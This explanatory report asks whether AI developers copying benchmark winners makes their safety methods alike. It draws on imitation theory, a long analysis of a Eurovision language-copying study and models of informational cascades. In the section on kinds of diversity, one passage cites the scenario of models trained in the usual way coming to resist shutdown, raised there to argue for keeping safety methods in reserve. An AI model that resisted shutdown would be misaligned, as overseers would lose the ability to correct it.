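# Does copying what wins on benchmarks make AI developers' safety approaches more alike?

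## The question and the ideas it rests on

Companies that train general-purpose AI models compete largely in public, and much of that competition is over benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred maths problems with known answers or a collection of bugs in real software for a model to fix. Anyone can compare two models by running them on the same benchmark, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores. In this report, "developer" means a company that trains leading general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the science for governments, uses the word more broadly to mean any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI systems.

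A leaderboard shows AI developers which of them is ahead. Published papers and staff who change jobs often give the others some idea of how the leader got there, which they can then copy. *Breaking the code* (Nunes Amaral, Capozzi and Helbing, 2026) describes a similar pattern in Eurovision, where countries turned to English lyrics after years of public results. If every developer copies the approach that tops the benchmarks, do they also end up with the same safety methods and blind spots?

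The word for that outcome, monoculture, comes from farming. Here it describes a research field in which nearly everyone uses one method and so shares its weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026), a philosophical paper, warns that AI systems tend towards similar architectures, training and evaluation criteria, which may bring efficiency now but reduce adaptability later, just as a uniform crop does well in the conditions it suits and badly in others. This is an analogy, so it can't show whether AI safety methods fail the way crops do.

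### Why competitors come to resemble one another

Suppose three developers announce within a year that they have begun training their models on feedback from another model. This could be imitation, where one developer did it, did well, and the others followed. It could also be independent convergence, where each reached the same solution alone because the problem, or the available hardware and software, favoured it. Or all three may have responded to a common pressure, such as a new law, a demand from large customers, a supplier's terms, or engineers who move between the companies and bring their habits with them.

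Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why do firms imitate each other?*, sort theories of business imitation into two groups. In the first, a firm imitates others because it believes they know something it doesn't. In the second, it imitates rivals to keep up with them, whether or not it thinks the move is good. An AI developer might adopt a training technique for the first reason and publish a safety policy for the second. Either motive can produce herding, where many competitors choose an option because others chose it or won with it.

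Developers who copy a winner may copy traits that did not cause the win. Posen and colleagues (2020), in *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies*, quote the economist Armen Alchian, who wrote in 1950 that people associate success with whatever successful enterprises have in common. A winning formula is a trait that competitors identify in this way and copy in the hope of winning. A model at the top of a leaderboard has hundreds of ingredients, and its rank does not show which of them mattered. Rivals may copy ingredients that made no difference along with those that helped, and a safety method could be either kind.

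The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) divide the subject differently in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, first published in 1983. They describe three processes by which organisations in one field grow alike, which are roughly pressure from the state or from whoever controls resources (coercive), copying under uncertainty (mimetic), and the shared standards of a profession (normative). Only the mimetic process is imitation, and the other two are forms of common pressure. Their list leaves out independent convergence on a good technical solution, which is a real omission when the organisations are solving engineering problems.

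Imitation, independent convergence and common pressure are hard to tell apart. The economist Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares the task to watching a person and their mirror image move together. An observer who knew nothing of optics could not tell, however long they watched, whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both. Manski distinguishes endogenous effects, where a group's behaviour changes its members' behaviour, from correlated effects, where members act alike because they face similar environments or have similar characteristics. Imitation is an endogenous effect, while independent convergence and common pressure are mostly correlated effects.

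A simplified version of the model in Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, shows where the difficulty lies. Let *y* be how fully a developer adopts some method, on a scale from 0 to 1, and write

*y* = β*m* + γ*z* + *u*

where *m* is average adoption among the developers it watches, *z* stands for its own circumstances (legal duties, customers, hardware), and *u* gathers up everything unobserved and averages zero. The number β measures copying and γ measures the pull of circumstances. But *m* is itself the average of the *y*s. Averaging both sides over the group gives *m* = β*m* + γ*z̄*, with *z̄* the average circumstances, and therefore, as long as β is not 1,

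*m* = γ*z̄* / (1 − β).

Suppose all developers face identical circumstances, *z* = 1. If nobody copies (β = 0) and circumstances have an effect of γ = 0.6, average adoption is 0.6. If copying is strong (β = 0.5) and circumstances have half that effect (γ = 0.3), average adoption is 0.3 / 0.5, also 0.6. Both cases produce the same data, so more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. Manski proves that researchers can recover β from such data in this model only when members' circumstances are moderately related to their group, neither fixed by it nor independent of it. Researchers also have to know beforehand who watches whom. A handful of companies that hire from one pool of specialists and sell to many of the same customers is probably fairly close to the case in which β can't be recovered.

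Manski lists three sources of evidence on such effects: controlled experiments that assign people to groups at random, people's own explanations of their actions, and records of behaviour. His negative results concern the records, and the other two sources offer ways round this problem. An experimenter can control whether people see others' choices, and a developer can state that it took a method from a rival's paper. Identifying the cause matters because different causes call for different responses. If developers are copying what wins on a leaderboard, changing what it rewards might make their approaches diverge again. If a law has made them alike, the legislature would have to change it, and if they have all found the best available method, there may be nothing to fix.

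### What developers do about safety

A safety approach is a method or policy meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. Some approaches work through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces or supplements the human raters with a model that judges answers against a "constitution", a list of principles written by people. Several developers also write a model specification, a longer document that describes how the model should behave in various situations and guides its training and testing.

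Other approaches put safeguards around the finished model. Filters, usually separate programs, screen users' messages and the model's replies and block what looks dangerous. Interpretability research studies the computations inside the model that produce an answer. One branch, representation engineering, searches for the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a concept such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens that pattern.

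Two other families would change more of the usual recipe. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner, on the assumption that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood. In safety by design, researchers try to build systems whose structure rules out the danger. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the example of Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations, answer questions and state its uncertainty, but pursue no goals of its own.

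Safety frameworks are published, company-level policies. In them, a developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with biological weapons, and commits to particular measures if a model reaches a set threshold.

All of these approaches have a safety tax, which is the extra money, time or lost performance they involve compared with doing without them. Dung and Mai give an extreme example: the world could avoid catastrophe from advanced AI by building nothing more capable than the systems of 2010, but so many people would gain by breaking such a rule that it isn't a realistic proposal. Benchmark competition could favor methods with a lower safety tax. RLHF makes a raw model better at following instructions as well as less harmful, so a developer that copies a high-scoring recipe may adopt RLHF without ever weighing it as a safety decision. A method that lowers scores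 would not spread this way.

A failure mode is a condition under which a safety approach has a real chance of failing. RLHF depends on raters recognising good answers, so one failure mode is that the answers are too difficult for them to judge. Representation engineering may fail if the behaviour that matters has no stable internal pattern behind it. Debate may fail if people turn out to be as easy to persuade of falsehoods as of truths.

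Every known approach has failure modes, so many researchers favour defence in depth, which means using several protections at once so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Safety engineers often draw this as a row of Swiss cheese slices, with an accident wherever the holes line up. Bengio and colleagues use the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together reduce the risk considerably. Their glossary defines the layers as independent safeguards. Independence is the most important part of that definition, because extra layers add little if the same condition defeats them all.

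### Three meanings of diversity

"Diversity of safety approaches" can refer to differences between developers, among the protections inside one developer's system, or among the research directions people are pursuing, including those no product uses yet. (*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) uses "diversity in AI safety" to mean the variety in what language models produce, which is a separate matter.) One of these three kinds of diversity can increase while another decreases. Imagine a field of three developers, A, B and C, and two futures for it.

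| | Today | Future 1: all pool their methods | Future 2: all copy A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | RLHF | RLHF, filters, interpretability | RLHF |
| Developer B | Filters | RLHF, filters, interpretability | RLHF |
| Developer C | Interpretability | RLHF, filters, interpretability | RLHF |
| Different set-ups among developers | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Protections inside each system | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Research directions under study | 5 | 3 | 5 |

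The developers become identical in both futures, but their risks are very different. Suppose someone discovers a trick that defeats only RLHF. Today it would leave A unprotected. In Future 1 each system would lose one layer and keep two, so every developer would still have protection, whereas in Future 2 none would. Pooling has made the developers more alike and also safer against this trick.

Future 1 also has a weakness, shown in the last row. Researchers there have dropped two directions, say debate and safety by design, to work on the three that everyone uses. If a problem appears that defeats all three, the field has no other method ready. Dung and Mai argue for keeping methods in reserve for this reason. If models trained in the usual way came to resist being shut down, they argue, having another training method ready would help a great deal. Future 2 is fragile today but still has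 other methods in reserve. So knowing only that developers' safety approaches are converging isn't enough to tell whether the field has gained or lost. Any evidence of convergence has to come with an account of which diversity has shrunk and what the developers have converged on.

### The argument in four steps

The full argument from benchmarks to danger runs as follows.

1. Developers copy what tops benchmarks.
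2. This copying narrows the range of safety approaches.
3. Similar approaches fail together.
4. The field as a whole is less safe for it.

The whole argument is less likely to hold than any single step. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument only about one in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). But the later steps could hold even if the earlier ones were false. If a law or a shared supplier, rather than copying, had made developers' safety methods alike, the danger of those methods failing together would be the same.

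Step 1 is a claim about behaviour and its causes, so the problem of Manski's mirror applies to it. Contest records and the history of AI research can show that a technique spread after it won, but this pattern often fits other causes as well as imitation. Experiments are better evidence of cause because the experimenter decides who sees the ranking, though their participants play for small stakes and do not run AI companies. Developers' own statements come from the people whose behaviour is in question, but a company may have reasons not to disclose what it borrowed. Mathematical models can show what copying would do to a field if it took place, but they cannot establish that it does.

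The natural evidence for step 2 is the research papers, model specifications and safety frameworks that developers publish. A reader can compare these and count what they share. But developers do not disclose everything they do. Even if their documents became more alike, that would not by itself show that benchmarks were the cause, since nobody can observe the same companies in a world without leaderboards.

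Step 3 is the easiest to test directly. Researchers can try the same attack on several developers' models and see whether it works on all of them. They can also work out the conditions under which each safety method would fail and look for overlaps. Attack trials cover only the failures someone thought to try, on current models. Analysing the methods can anticipate failures in future models, but it relies more on judgement.

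Nobody can run an experiment on step 4, because it concerns a whole field over many years. Judging it also means weighing gains against losses, since uniformity may spread a weakness to every developer but may also bring a sound method to developers that had none. The nearest thing to a test is the accident records of other industries that have used common designs for decades, to the extent that their machines and rules resemble those of AI.

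## Seventy years of Eurovision songs

In the Eurovision Song Contest, broadcasters from Europe and a few countries beyond it each enter one song a year, and juries and viewers vote for their favourites. The contest is a good place to look for copying because any broadcaster can listen to past winners, read their lyrics and see how many points each country gave them. Nunes Amaral and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Royal Society Open Science*, collected 1,763 songs that 51 countries entered between 1956 and 2024. They concluded that countries had learned from past results what wins, above all that English lyrics help. Some countries probably did, but the statistics behind the general claim are weaker than they look, and a similar study of AI developers would have the same problem.

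### Measuring a song

The researchers took the songs' languages and points from Wikipedia and the lyrics from a lyrics website. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o tag each song with up to three of eleven themes, such as nostalgia, pain or rebellion.

Nunes Amaral and colleagues measured the songs' sound using scores that the streaming service Spotify gives to recordings. Danceability combines tempo, beat strength and steadiness of rhythm. Acousticness is Spotify's confidence, from 0 to 1, that a track is acoustic, and valence is how cheerful the music sounds. Spotify does not disclose how it calculates any of these. In a May 2025 draft of the study, they checked the scores by training a program to guess a song's decade from its audio scores and genre. The program scored 0.41 on a measure where random guessing would score 0.18, and most of its wrong guesses were off by one decade. So the scores do reflect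 some of how the music changed.

The genre data are less reliable. The researchers used a classifier that someone else had trained on 1,000 thirty-second clips in ten genres, from blues to rock. The classifier was about 82% accurate. They then merged the ten genres into pop (including disco), rock (including metal) and everything else. These categories include no separate label for Portuguese fado or Balkan folk.

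### English among the winners

According to Nunes Amaral and colleagues, 40 to 60% of winning songs were in English by the 1970s, and nearly 80% were by the early 1990s. The rest of the field switched abruptly to English in 1999. The researchers put the share of songs since then that are wholly or partly in English at "over 70%" in one place and "around 80%" in another. French, once the most common language among winners, nearly disappeared from the top songs after 1990. The researchers interpret the switch as other countries learning from years of winning songs that singing in English improved their chances.

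For most of those years, however, the rules kept the other countries from acting on the lesson. After Sweden sang in English in 1965, the organisers required every country to sing in one of its own languages. They dropped the rule in 1973, brought it back in 1977 and dropped it again in 1999. The pattern among the winners is different when they are sorted by these periods.

| Years | Language rule | Contests | Won with a song wholly or partly in English | Of these, won by Ireland or the UK |
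|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1965 | Free choice | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1966–1972 | National languages only | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 1973–1976 | Free choice | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977–1998 | National languages only | 22 | 8 | 8 |
| 1999–2026 | Free choice | 27 | 23 | 0 |

(The 1969 contest ended in a four-way tie that included the UK, and it counts here as a win in English. There was no contest in 2020.)

From 1977 to 1998, every English-language winner came from Ireland or the UK. Malta was the only other country allowed to enter songs in English, apart from exceptions the organisers made in 1977. Ireland's wins in 1992, 1993, 1994 and 1996 largely account for the figure of nearly 80% for the early 1990s. Johnny Logan and Brendan Graham wrote or sang five of Ireland's six winners from 1977 to 1998. A rival broadcaster could have concluded from these wins that it should enter a song in English, or that it should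 hire a successful songwriter such as Graham.

Even so, Ireland and the UK entered roughly a tenth of the songs in those years and took more than a third of the wins. Neither has won since other countries were allowed to sing in English. Green (2025) argues in *Is English still the lingua franca of Eurovision?* that the two countries had been relying on their language advantage and lost it in 1999. That may be right, but the contest also grew to about 40 countries. If every country had an equal chance, a given pair would go this long without a win about one time in five.

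The better evidence comes from 1973 to 1976, when any country could choose English and only a modest number did. Sweden won in English with ABBA's "Waterloo" in 1974, the Netherlands did the same with "Ding-a-dong" in 1975, and the UK won in 1976. The Flemish broadcaster BRT reportedly noticed that all three winners were English-language pop songs by well-known groups, and it copied that formula by choosing three pop groups to compete for Belgium's place in 1977. The organisers had just restored the language rule, but they excused Belgium and Germany because their selections were too far along to change. Belgium's entry, "A Million in One, Two, Three", came seventh.

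Eurovision permanently dropped its national-language rule in 1999, and 14 of that year's 23 songs had English lyrics (Wetherbee, 2023). This many countries would probably not have switched immediately unless they already believed that English helped. But the rule change explains the timing of the jump, and the belief could have come from the global music market as easily as from Eurovision results.

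Lyrics averaged about 230 words from 1975 until 1999, when they grew by about 20%. Nunes Amaral and colleagues count this as another learned trait, since the top three songs had already been getting longer. But English tends to use more and shorter words than, say, Finnish or Turkish, so a country that switched only its language to English would probably have sung more words too. The songs that won were also often unusually short or long, which makes length an odd trait to copy from them.

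### The two regressions

To test for learning country by country, Nunes Amaral and colleagues fitted two statistical models. The first concerns danceability. For each year *y*, they took the five highest-placed songs in each of the previous five contests and averaged their danceability. Call this average *T*(*y*). They then fitted a straight line for each country,

danceability of the country's song in year *y* = *a* + *b* · *T*(*y*) + error,

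where *a* is the country's own starting level and *b* is how strongly its songs move with recent top songs. If *b* is 1, a rise of 0.1 in the average goes with a rise of 0.1 in the country's next song. If *b* is 0, the country's songs are unrelated to what did well. The fit was statistically significant for eight countries.

The second model concerns language. A song either includes English or it doesn't, so a straight line won't do, and the researchers used logistic regression, which predicts a probability. Let *p* be the chance that a country's song includes English in year *y*, and *E*(*y*) the share of top-three songs with English over the previous five years. Then

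log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* · *E*(*y*).

With invented values of *a* = −4 and *b* = 8, a country would have an 8% chance of using English when a fifth of recent top songs were in English, 50% when half were, and 92% when four-fifths were. This model was significant for ten countries.

Neither model could be fitted to every country. In their 2025 draft, Nunes Amaral and colleagues listed eight countries where the language model failed. France, Italy, Portugal and Spain mostly kept to their own languages, Israel mixed languages, and Luxembourg had stopped competing after 1993. Cyprus and Denmark switched to English too abruptly for the model to fit. When a country never sings in English before a certain point and always does afterwards, the best-fitting curve is infinitely steep and the calculation never converges, so a missing result does not mean that a country learned nothing.

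The choice of model is a bigger worry. For each trait, the researchers could compare a country with the winner, the top three, the top five or all songs, using three time delays and three averaging windows. This gave them up to 36 versions, and they reported the best one. Even if a country ignored past results, about two in 36 such tests would pass the usual 5% threshold on average. The best version also changed between the draft and the published article.

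| | Draft, May 2025 | Published article, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danceability: best predictor | All other countries, previous 3 years | Top five songs, previous 5 years |
| Danceability: countries with a significant fit | 11 of 20 | 8 |
| English: best predictor | Top five songs, previous 3 years | Top three songs, previous 5 years |
| English: countries with a significant fit | 10 of 18 | 10 |

The change is small for English, but it affects what the danceability result means. A country that follows the top five is copying winners, while a country that follows everybody may only be following a general trend. If revising the analysis can switch the result between these two patterns, the data probably aren't good enough to distinguish them reliably.

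### Learning or shared fashion

Eight or ten countries are unlikely to show the same pattern by luck alone, and fashion is a much better explanation. The average danceability of entries peaked in the late 1970s, fell until the mid-1990s, peaked again in the early 2000s, dipped until the mid-2010s and has risen since. The first peak coincides with disco. If every songwriter in Europe had listened to disco on the radio and none had ever watched Eurovision, each country's songs would still have become more danceable at about the same time, as would the top five, and the regression would show a link between them.

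This is Manski's mirror again, and the usual remedy doesn't work here. A statistician worried about common trends would normally add a control for each year, which absorbs anything that affects all countries at once. But in any given year every country looks back on the same top five, so the predictor has only one value per year and the control would absorb it too. The model therefore can't separate the effect of danceable recent top songs from the effect of anything else shared by all countries that year.

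The model of song language has the same weakness, but more severely, because its data evidently cover years before and after the rule change. If they didn't, Denmark's switch could not have been too abrupt to fit. A country might have sung in its own language until 1998 because it had to, and in English from 1999 because its singers wanted careers abroad, without paying any attention to the results. The share of English among top songs also rose after 1999, since most entrants were now singing in English, so the model would count this country as having learned from winners.

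Nunes Amaral and colleagues report similar fits for acousticness, but this adds little independent evidence, because acousticness tends to fall as danceability rises. Their results on themes suggest that entries followed fashion rather than copying winners. Songs about desperation became more common over the decades, although the top songs featured that theme less than the average entry did. If countries had been copying winners, the theme should have become less common. The researchers suggest that entries reflected moods in the wider culture.

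A better test would compare Eurovision entries with songs from the same country's charts that were never entered in the contest. If only the entries drifted towards recent winners, fashion could not fully explain the drift. Another would look at very close votes, where chance largely decides which of two different songs wins, and check whether later entries were more like the winner or the runner-up. Researchers could also control what competitors see, as in a laboratory contest called the Art Exhibition Game.

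### When every song has the winning trait

Singing in English may have helped a country most when few others could do it. Nunes Amaral and colleagues call what followed a Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. They argue that once most songs are danceable pop in English, these traits are "necessary to avoid failure, but not sufficient to guarantee success". They also point out that France, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and the UK took most of the top-three places in the early decades, whereas they are now spread almost evenly among countries.

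The list of winners fits the claim that English lost its advantage. Songs wholly or partly in English won 21 of the 25 contests from 1999 to 2024. If 80% of all entries had some English, choosing winners at random would have produced 20 such winners on average, and if 70% did, 17 or 18. The difference is too small to show that English still helped.

Palacios-Hidalgo and Huertas-Abril (2025), in *Do songs in English do better?*, checked the lyrics of 1,721 entries and found English in 48.5% of them but in only 45.3% of songs that reached the top five. They still conclude that English songs do better, partly because English is the most common language among winners. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because both pool nearly seventy years of contests. English went from rare to common as the contest grew from about 15 countries to 40, which cut the share of entries that could reach the top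 five from a third to an eighth. Pooling therefore makes English songs look less successful than they were, and a fair test would compare songs within the same year.

Pop music followed a different course from English. Entries have become steadily more pop, but only about half of the winners since around 1970 have been pop songs. The researchers also found no significant link after 1984 between the audio scores of one year's winner and the next. In their account, top songs depart from the average and other entrants then imitate them, so the winning style keeps changing. A country that copies last year's winner is therefore too late, and its song resembles several others.

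### Countries and organisers that went their own way

France, Italy, Portugal and Spain saw the same results as everyone else but mostly kept singing in their own languages. Nunes Amaral and colleagues think it unlikely that these countries missed the lesson. They suggest that the four value showing their culture above winning, and that French, Portuguese and Spanish have large audiences around the world anyway. *Why the Eurovision Song Contest Never Fails to Entertain* (2026), a summary of the study by the Complexity Science Hub, where one of the study's authors works, instead explains that these countries use their identity to stand out. That would make singing in their own languages a way of trying to win, which is nearly the opposite claim. The results are consistent with either explanation, as Portugal won in Portuguese in 2017 and Italy won in Italian in 2021.

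Copying also drew political criticism at home. Wetherbee recounts that when France's 2008 contestant sang in English, a government minister objected and a member of parliament complained to the broadcaster. Spain's royal language academy criticised a later singer for using mostly English.

The organisers want an exciting show, and similar songs with a predictable winner don't make one. Nunes Amaral and colleagues interpret the changes of 2004 and after, with many more countries, semi-finals and a greater role for viewers' votes, as a response to songs growing alike. This is possible, but the institute's own summary gives a simpler reason for the semi-finals: too many countries wanted to take part. Other changes concerned fairness. The organisers brought back juries after complaints about tactical voting. The Conversation (2026) reports that before the 2026 contest, broadcasters voted for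 a rule to limit outside campaigning.

The old rule that countries sing in their own languages did the most for variety. English spread when the organisers lifted the rule in 1973, declined when they restored it in 1977, and became dominant after they lifted it again in 1999. From 1977 to 1999, the rule kept the languages different regardless of what broadcasters had learned about winning.

### The 2025 and 2026 contests

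The study, whose data end in 2024, found no sign of English retreating, but it did retreat the following year. In 2016, only three songs had no English. In 2025, by Green's count, 17 of 37 had none, 14 were entirely in English and six were mixed. The winner, Austria's "Wasted Love", was the only song in the top 15 entirely in English, and it was hardly standard pop. DW (2025) describes it as pop-opera, sung by a classically trained countertenor. Sweden's song about saunas, the country's first entry in Swedish since 1998, had been the favourite and came fourth.

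In 2026, 15 of 35 songs were entirely in English, seven were mixed and 13 had no English. Bulgaria won in English with "Bangaranga", which had not been among the favourites, according to Michigan Public (2026). It took 516 points to Israel's 343 and Romania's 296 (Euronews, 2026). Three of the top five songs were entirely in English, Israel's mixed French, Hebrew and English, and Italy came fifth in Italian. The two years are not quite comparable, because five broadcasters, including Spain's, boycotted the 2026 contest over Israel's participation.

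These results are hard to reconcile with the stronger half of the Red Queen claim, that English is necessary to avoid failure. In 2025, 14 of the top 15 songs either used no English or mixed it with another language. Countries also don't seem to be following one simple recipe. After winning in English, Austria entered a song in German, while Sweden went back to English.

The return of other languages may itself be a case of copying. Wetherbee dates it from 2018, the year after Portugal's win, and Italy and Ukraine then won in their own languages in 2021 and 2022. Green's explanation is that viewers can now look up and translate lyrics online. But if broadcasters did copy Portugal, they copied its choice to sing in its own language, and countries that all do that sound less alike. So whether copying makes competitors more alike depends on what they think they are copying.

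### From songs to benchmarks

In the institute's summary, the researchers say that academic fields and companies also grow alike once a successful approach spreads. They offer this as an analogy and did not test it. The comparison with AI developers holds most easily for their basic situation, which is much like that of the Belgian broadcaster in 1977. Results are public, and rivals study them without knowing for certain what made the winner win.

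Eurovision competitors can hear everything in a rival's song that viewers vote on, but AI developers see only part of how a rival's high-scoring model was made, and companies keep much of the rest secret. This secrecy may preserve some variety, since each company has to work out the missing parts for itself. It also means outsiders could not repeat the Eurovision regressions on AI models without guessing at many of the traits.

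Eurovision also produces one ranking a year, while developers compete on many benchmarks and can run them at any time. Developers could therefore become less alike, with one aiming to lead in coding and another in mathematics. They could also converge faster if a single technique raises most of the scores at once.

The judging differs even more. A Eurovision song can gain by being different, because people who have heard twenty danceable songs in English may welcome a countertenor. A mathematics benchmark gives a correct answer the same mark however many other models reached it in the same way, so it lacks one of the forces that kept Eurovision winners varied. Viewers can also hear whether a song is in English, but nobody can tell from a coding test score how the developer made its model safe. A safety method would therefore have to spread along with something that raises scores, as RLHF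 can.

Eurovision's organisers could also make every country sing in its own language, but none of the many groups that publish AI benchmarks can make a developer use particular methods.

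## Mathematical models of copying the leader

The Eurovision results could not show how much of the drift towards English came from copying, or whether copying harmed the contest. In a mathematical model, the amount of copying is known, because the modeller decides who copies whom and then works out what happens to the group. Copying can help everyone or leave everyone stuck with a poor choice, depending largely on how much of the winner's evidence the copier can see and whether anyone keeps testing the alternatives.

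### Following the choices of others

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, analysed people who make the same yes-or-no decision one after another. Suppose they are AI developers deciding whether to adopt a new training method, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each developer runs a private test that gives the right answer with probability *p*, and can see what earlier developers chose but not their test results. Every developer reasons correctly from this information and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

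Suppose the method is good and *p* is 0.7. The first developer follows its test result, so the second can infer that result from the first one's choice. If the second developer's own test gives the same result, it makes the same choice. If not, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin. There are six possible combinations of test results and coin tosses.

| First test | Second test | Coin toss | Probability | Result |
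|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | None | 0.490 | Both adopt |
| Right | Wrong | Adopt | 0.105 | Both adopt |
| Right | Wrong | Reject | 0.105 | They differ |
| Wrong | Right | Adopt | 0.105 | They differ |
| Wrong | Right | Reject | 0.105 | Both reject |
| Wrong | Wrong | None | 0.090 | Both reject |

Now suppose the first two developers have both rejected the method, but the third developer's test favours it. Its own result cancels out the first developer's. The second developer's choice is weak evidence, because it may have come from a coin toss, but it still points towards rejection. So the third developer rejects the method despite its own test. Later developers can't infer its test result from that choice, because it would have rejected the method either way. The fourth developer is therefore in the same position, as is every developer after it. This is called an informational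 cascade, in which people follow those ahead of them whatever their own information suggests.

The first two developers start a wrong cascade with probability 0.105 + 0.090 = 0.195. With probability 0.21 they differ, in which case their evidence cancels out and the third developer starts afresh. If *w* is the chance that the queue eventually settles on the wrong choice, then

*w* = 0.195 + 0.21*w*, so *w* = 0.195 / 0.79 ≈ 0.247.

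For any *p* above one half, the formula is *w* = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²).

About a quarter of queues therefore end up wrong, however long they are. A developer that ignored the others and trusted its own test would be wrong 30% of the time, so a thousand developers watching one another do only slightly better than one working alone. A majority vote among eleven independent tests would be wrong only about 8% of the time, because it would use every result, whereas nearly all the results in the queue stay private.

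A well-regarded leader can make this worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first person's information is slightly better than everyone else's, the second person copies the first, and so does everyone after that. All their choices then depend on one person's information. If the first person's information were slightly worse than the others', the second person would act on their own information, and everyone from the third onwards would be better off.

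Cascades are also fragile, because later followers add no evidence to what the first few people supplied. A single public result, even one slightly less reliable than a private test, is enough to make people consult their own information again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that, with *p* at 0.75 and no public results, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public result per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

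Benchmarks provide public results of this kind about capability. A developer that has copied a useless ingredient can discover this by training a model without it and running the benchmark again. Developers have much less chance to correct mistakes about safety methods, because they can often see that a rival uses a method but have few results on how well it prevents rare, serious harm. A mistaken cascade could therefore last longer for a safety method than for a technique that raises scores. Zollman (2025) notes in the review *Beliefs and Social Networks* that a group will eventually get the answer right if there is some chance that a person will receive evidence strong enough to outweigh any crowd. For a safety method, that evidence might be a serious accident.

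### Searching a rugged landscape

The queue involves one decision, but building a model involves hundreds, and the best choice for one often depends on the others. Modellers represent such problems with an NK landscape. A solution is a string of *N* yes-or-no choices, and each choice's contribution to the total score depends on *K* of the others. When *K* is 0, a team can reach the best solution by settling each choice separately. As *K* rises, the landscape becomes rugged, with many local peaks. A local peak is a solution that any single change would make worse, even though a better solution exists.

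In an invented problem with three yes-or-no choices, the leading team has answered no to all three and scores 7, and changing any one answer would lower its score. A rival has answered yes, yes, no and scores 6. If the rival copies the leader, it gains a point this round, but both teams are then stuck at 7. If it tries changing its own third answer instead, it reaches yes, yes, yes, which scores 10. The leader can then copy it, and both teams end up three points higher than if the rival had copied the leader.

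Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated a hundred searchers on landscapes like this. In each round, a searcher copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour was doing better, and otherwise tried one change of its own. Groups improved fastest at first when everyone could see everyone else, but they ended up with better solutions when good solutions spread slowly, because members explored more of the landscape before settling on the same solution.

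*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) applies this approach to scientists who take advice from AI. It simulates 100 research teams working on a problem with 20 choices. AI can advise on ten computational choices, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to run a clinical trial. Each team can explore only some of the choices by itself. In the simplest version, the AI recommends the best-performing team's answers to the ten computational choices, and each team adopts them if they raise its score. This is close to one AI developer copying another, because a developer can often learn only part of a winner's recipe.

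Uniform advice reduced the variety of the teams' approaches by 25% on average. Whether that hurt them depended on how separable the two halves of the problem were. Fazelpour and colleagues measured separability as the share of each choice's dependencies that lie within its own half, including its dependence on itself. When the share was 80% or more, teams that used the AI system moderately reached better final solutions than teams without it. At 70% or less, the system brought negligible benefits at best and did harm when teams used it often. The leader's computational choices suited the leader's other ten choices, which the copying teams did not share.

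Teams that could explore only five of the 20 choices on their own still had a small benefit from AI at the end. More capable teams, which could explore 15, also gained early but often finished worse off than similar teams without AI. If this carries over to AI developers, the companies best able to do their own research have the least reason to copy.

Fazelpour and colleagues also tried two ways of making the advice less uniform. In the first, the AI system picked at random from the top tenth of teams instead of always recommending the leader. This worked well when the halves of the problem were fully separable, but not when they were closely linked, because the teams still received advice that did not fit. In the second, the system identified the single change that would most improve each team's own solution. This helped under a much wider range of conditions, and with light use it kept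 variety at least as high as it was without AI.

In another test, the system again copied a whole set of ten answers from another team, but it chose the set that would work best for the team that asked. This did substantially better than copying the leader. Much of the damage therefore came from ignoring whether the answers suited the team, and less of it came from copying itself.

These results probably understate the harm bad advice can do. The simulated teams could measure the effect of any change immediately and perfectly, so poor advice only wasted a round. An AI developer that borrows a training recipe can see the benchmark score rise at once, but may not discover until much later that the recipe weakened a safeguard. The simulated teams also did not compete, because each team's reward depended only on its own solution.

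Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, found a similar reversal between early and late results in real, though very small, language models. They repeatedly trained models on text the models had generated. A single model trained on all the data did best at first, but over ten rounds, four models each trained on a quarter of it had the best average performance. These models pooled their output and did not imitate a winner, so the experiment supports the value of variety but does not test copying.

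### When only users of a method learn about it

In the cascade, every developer gets a test result whatever it decides. In many real cases, people learn about a method only while someone is using it, so a group that abandons a good method may never discover its mistake. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives an example with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. The researchers put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two optimists try it, while the two sceptics stay with the old treatment, whose success rate everyone already knows.

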